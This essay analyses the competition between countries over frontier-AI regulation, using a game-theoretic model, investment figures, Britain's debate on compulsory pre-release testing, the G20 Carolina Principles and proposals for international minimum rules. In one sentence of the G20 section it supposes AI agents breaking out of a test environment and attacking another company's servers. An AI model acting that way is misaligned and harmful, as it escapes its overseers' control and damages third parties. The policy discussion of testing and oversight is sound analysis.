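Few of these offers have much to do with catastrophic risk. A growth zone mostly affects people who live nearby, and a copyright exception affects authors. A government could offer both and still require every frontier developer to test its models for hacking skills. Liability limits and promises not to legislate come closer to giving up safety, because liability limits reduce what victims can recover after harm and promises not to legislate rule out new legal duties to prevent it.

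### A two-country game

Suppose two countries of equal size each choose strict or light rules for frontier developers. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a country cares about, including investment and safety. Country A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B is strict | B is light |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is light** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country B is strict, country A gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from light ones, because developers move there. If B is light, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from light ones. The same holds for B, so each country does better with light rules whatever the other does. Both choose light rules and get 1 each, although strict rules in both countries would have given them 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when both governments are careful and well informed.

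Now suppose that a strict country keeps out products that break its rules, and that this lowers the payoff of a country that is alone in having light rules from 4 to 2. That is less than the 3 it would get by being strict too, so A now prefers to be strict if B is strict. If B is light, A still prefers to be light. It is therefore stable for both countries to be strict or for both to be light, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

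If A thinks B will be strict with probability *q*, strict rules are worth 3*q* to A on average, and light rules are worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Strict rules are therefore better if *q* is above one half. More generally, if exclusion lowers the payoff of a country that alone has light rules by *e*, strict rules are better when *q* is above 1/*e*. When *e* is 4, A needs to be only slightly more than 25% confident that B will be strict. When *e* is below 1, light rules are better whatever A expects. Market size therefore matters a great deal, since losing access to the EU's 450 million people would hurt a developer's home country far more than losing access to Singapore.

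A country that excludes a product also hurts itself, because its own hospitals and banks lose access to it. If a lone strict country loses 1 this way, the required confidence rises from one half to two thirds. British ministers who oppose compulsory testing are in effect saying that this loss would be large for Britain.

The game assumes that strict rules are worth having if everyone adopts them, and it can't be used to test that assumption. A pragmatist who thinks such rules are mostly waste would give "both light" the payoff of 3 and "both strict" the payoff of 1. With those payoffs, competition would do some good by getting rid of bad rules.

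The game also has only one round. If the countries play repeatedly, even the original version can support strict rules, provided that each would respond to the other's switch to light rules by adopting light rules permanently. Both then stay strict if each values next year's result at least a third as much as this year's. But a data centre stays where it is for decades, so retaliation may come too late to win it back.

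Perhaps the biggest omission is the difference between countries. The United States has most of the leading developers and could lose them. Britain mostly buys their models, so it has less investment to lose by regulating them but depends more on their willingness to sell. Damage also crosses borders. A model hosted in a country with light rules could help someone attack power stations in a country with strict ones.

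### Where the investment goes

Announced investments are the easiest evidence to find, although companies often announce more than they build.

| Country | Announced AI investment | Rough share of one year's GDP | General statute covering frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €109 billion, at the Paris AI summit (February 2025) | 4% | Yes, the AI Act |
| United States | $500 billion over four years, for OpenAI's Stargate project (January 2025) | 2% | No federal one |
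| United Kingdom | £31 billion from American technology companies (September 2025) | 1% | No |
| India | $32.5 billion from Google and Microsoft (late 2025) | 1% | No |

The country with the strictest law on frontier models received the largest investment pledge relative to its economy. This makes it hard to argue that the AI Act keeps data centres out of Europe, though it doesn't show that strict rules attract money, because the list is far from complete and the pledges cover different periods. The Act also gives developers no obvious reason to build elsewhere, since those that sell to Europeans have the same duties wherever they put their computers.

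Electricity explains more about where AI investment goes than regulation does. France's nuclear plants produce so much that the country exported a record 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. Ireland has the same AI Act, low corporate taxes and a long record of attracting American technology companies. But data centres used 22% of its electricity in 2024, and for several years its grid operator had accepted hardly any new ones around Dublin. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the data centre for the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts. That is about three times the capacity of all Britain's data centres in autumn 2024.

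Chips can matter as much as electricity, and the host country may have no control over their supply. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates had the land, energy and money, but the best chips needed American export licences, and the Emirati company G42 had to wait until November for approval of a large shipment. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain can each be carried out by only one to three companies in the world.

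Capital and talent affect where companies start and where they do research. Europe's venture capital industry is much smaller than America's relative to the economy, and would remain so if the EU repealed the AI Act. Google DeepMind keeps its headquarters in London, despite British copyright law and expensive electricity, largely because the company developed there and the researchers are there.

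Rules have some influence on AI investment. Venture investment in Europe fell relative to the United States after the GDPR, and copyright may be one reason developers train their models outside Britain. But Japan has one of the most generous copyright exceptions in the world and no fines in its AI law, and its gap in private AI investment has still widened. A government that wants more data centres should probably start with its electricity grid, because dropping safety tests for frontier models would do little for a builder waiting for a grid connection.

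### Britain's access argument

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. His argument has three premises:

1. Foreign companies build the frontier models.
2. If Britain made testing compulsory, it could lose access to them.
3. That loss would outweigh the gain from testing.

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. MPs on the business committee accept this but still want compulsory access to models. According to *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026), Reynolds thinks having rules but no AI companies is no better for a country than having AI companies but no rules. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU does roughly the same for AI sold there,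 and British safety standards apply to cars built in Japan.

Reynolds has a better point about the limits of such a law. Corbett (2026) reports in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Even if Britain refuses to admit a dangerous model, a criminal in another country can still use it to attack a British hospital.

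### What developers did in Europe

The EU is the best test of the second premise, because developers there have had to operate under rules they disliked. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have since signed the code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but didn't withdraw from Europe.

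However, developers have delayed or withheld products because of regulation. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about two months after most of the world because of questions from the Irish privacy regulator. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, then brought it back with an age check and clearer privacy notices. Meta withheld the licence for some of its Llama models from companies based in the EU, blaming regulatory uncertainty.

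Developers usually comply with EU rules, often after a delay, and occasionally hold a product back. This is an imperfect precedent for Britain. The delays were mostly about privacy, and the EU does not make developers wait for an official test before release, although it can now demand access to a model. Britain's market is also much smaller than the EU's, with about 69 million people, so a developer would lose less by leaving.

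Britain's risk therefore depends on what it requires. The AI Security Institute already examines new models by agreement with their developers. A law requiring developers to keep cooperating would add little to their costs. But if Britain required special tests and its own approval before every release, some companies might well launch there last.

The greater danger comes from Washington. In September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute could test them, "Because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By then Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration reversed its request in October, according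 to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Britain had no law on frontier testing when this happened, so avoiding legislation did not protect its access. It did not protect access in June either, when British customers lost Anthropic's Fable 5 because the US government had restricted its use by foreigners. But the September dispute also gives Reynolds some support. If British law had required a test before release while the White House was asking developers not to allow one, Anthropic could not have satisfied both governments, and it would probably have postponed the British launch. Officials reportedly fear that a new regulator would make the institute lose its early access to American models. This early access is separate from a bank's ability to buy a finished model, so Britain could lose one without the other.

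Parliament could reduce the conflict by accepting tests from approved foreign bodies, including American ones. A developer would then have to show that somebody competent and independent had tested the model, but the tester would not have to be a British official.

The government's own cyber security bill also weakens the second premise. If a legal duty to accept tests would drive developers away, the bill's inspection and testing powers should too. Ministers can answer that they would use those powers selectively, but that is a reason to draft the power carefully, which is much of what the committee wants.

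### Whether the loss would outweigh the gain

MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights want not only tests but also an oversight body "with teeth" that would cover the entire AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). The committee argues for compulsory powers because voluntary cooperation, on which the institute now depends, guarantees too little.

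At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, asked AI developers on security grounds to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. MI6 is tracking the possibility that AI will speed up access to chemical and biological weapons and help attackers damage critical infrastructure, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). This is the option-value argument for precaution, and it is particularly strong for models whose weights are published. She compared the tests to those for aircraft and medicines but didn't call for a statute.

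Testing also takes money. In Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli compares the institute's £80 million a year with the more than £2 trillion spent annually on AI worldwide, a ratio of about £1 to £25,000. A legal right to test every frontier model would be of limited use if the institute couldn't afford the tests.

The third premise is hard to assess because it requires estimating both sides. The committee cites estimates, derived from OECD research, that AI could add as much as £38 billion to British output each year for a decade. On the highest estimate, delaying all of Britain's use of AI by a month would leave annual output about £3 billion lower than otherwise. Holding back one model for a month would cost far less, since customers could still use existing models.

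A permanent loss would cost far more than a delay. The same estimates suggest that AI will make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If Britain lost a tenth of that gain, it would forgo £40 billion a year, and a testing law would have to prevent a great deal of harm to justify it. Developers' behaviour in Europe suggests that delays are much more likely than a permanent withdrawal, but the small chance of a larger loss still matters.

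Reynolds also argued, perhaps most convincingly, that Britain needs the newest models to deal with the risks they create. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had just told MPs that AI tools enabled an attack on the UK's benefits system. If attackers have a new model while British defenders are waiting for a certificate, the test makes the country less safe. The solution is to let defenders use the model during testing. Metreweli asked for something similar when she urged developers to put defenders first if a model has serious offensive abilities.

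A British test wouldn't stop foreign attackers from using a model that is on sale elsewhere. Much of the test's benefit therefore has to come from what it reveals. If the institute learns before launch that a new model can break into a common type of industrial controller, power companies can start fixing theirs then, rather than after the model is announced.

Both sides' arguments are weaker for open-weight models. Lin notes that Alibaba's Qwen models recorded more than 3 billion downloads in six months. A British testing law could hardly cut off access to files that anybody can copy, so Reynolds has less to fear. But a Chinese developer that sells nothing in Britain could ignore the law, and British companies could probably still download its untested models.

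The access argument is therefore convincing against a British veto over every release, but fairly weak against a power to demand tests when they are needed. The second premise is plausible mainly because of American politics, which change quickly. On 9 October President Trump's own AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

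### The American appeal to the G20

The United States has also asked other governments to limit new AI rules. At a G20 meeting reported on 2 September 2026, the US technology adviser Michael Kratsios promoted the Carolina Principles. Countries that sign would apply existing law first and write new rules only where AI creates something "novel", according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. Kratsios said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem".

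This international promise is an example of regulatory pragmatism, and some of it is sensible. Twenty governments don't each need their own new definition of fraud by chatbot. A shared approach would also help a small company that wants to sell a hiring tool in several countries.

But the countries making the promise are in different positions. The United States has most of the companies that foreign rules would burden, while the damage from a bad model could fall anywhere. In the two-country game, the Carolina Principles would make both countries more likely to expect light rules and therefore choose them. That would be a good outcome only if strict rules are mostly waste. The principles would also weaken the Brussels effect, since American developers would have fewer foreign rules to adopt.

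The word "novel" allows more new regulation than the appeal suggests. AI agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company's servers are among the most novel problems in technology law, so a government could sign the principles and still argue that containing frontier models requires a new statute, though the US government might disagree.

According to TechRadar, Reuters reported that China had signed, but China had not confirmed it. A signature might not mean much, because China already has binding rules on generative AI and would presumably keep them. The industry was also divided. Elon Musk criticised European regulation at the event, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the G20 governments to establish safety testing.

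### Common minimum rules

Countries can avoid the worst of this competition by agreeing on a few rules that none of them will undercut. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a Manchester Compact on AI safety. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has outlined plans for agreement on technical standards, transparency and independent verification, while keeping the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish. Keeping that option is sensible because, if Britain promised to wait for everyone else, any country that disliked the compact could delay British law by negotiating slowly.

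Incident reporting is the most promising place to start. It doesn't delay a release, so a country gains little by refusing to require it. California and the EU already have reporting duties, New York's and Illinois's start in January, and Australia is preparing its own. Metreweli listed incident reporting among the things Britain and China could agree on, along with crisis hotlines, testing and evaluation, and the principle that humans must remain in control. Governments may find that principle easy to sign because it commits them to little.

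Common tests would be harder to agree on. A test that reveals how a model attacks power stations would also help an attacker, so the United States and China are unlikely to exchange the details. They might still agree on which dangers every developer must test for, and let each country choose the testers. Common rules on when to stop a release would be hardest, because a government would have to hold back its own company's best model while a rival was catching up.

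To enforce minimum rules, Belfield proposes an international agency that would check each country's rules for frontier developers. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. A country that chose light rules would therefore lose the hardware it needed to benefit from them. In effect, this would raise *e* for every country that buys chips abroad.

The supply chain is concentrated enough for this to be feasible. Belfield points out that comparable nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, far more than many steps in making AI chips have. But the plan depends on the United States, which has the most influence over who gets the chips and spent September asking governments not to write new AI rules. The plan would also do little to restrain the United States, or China if it learned to make equally good chips.

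The plan depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power in a few visible places. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, on the model of the nuclear regime. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so a compact that covers only the largest training runs may arrive after the abilities it was meant to control have spread.
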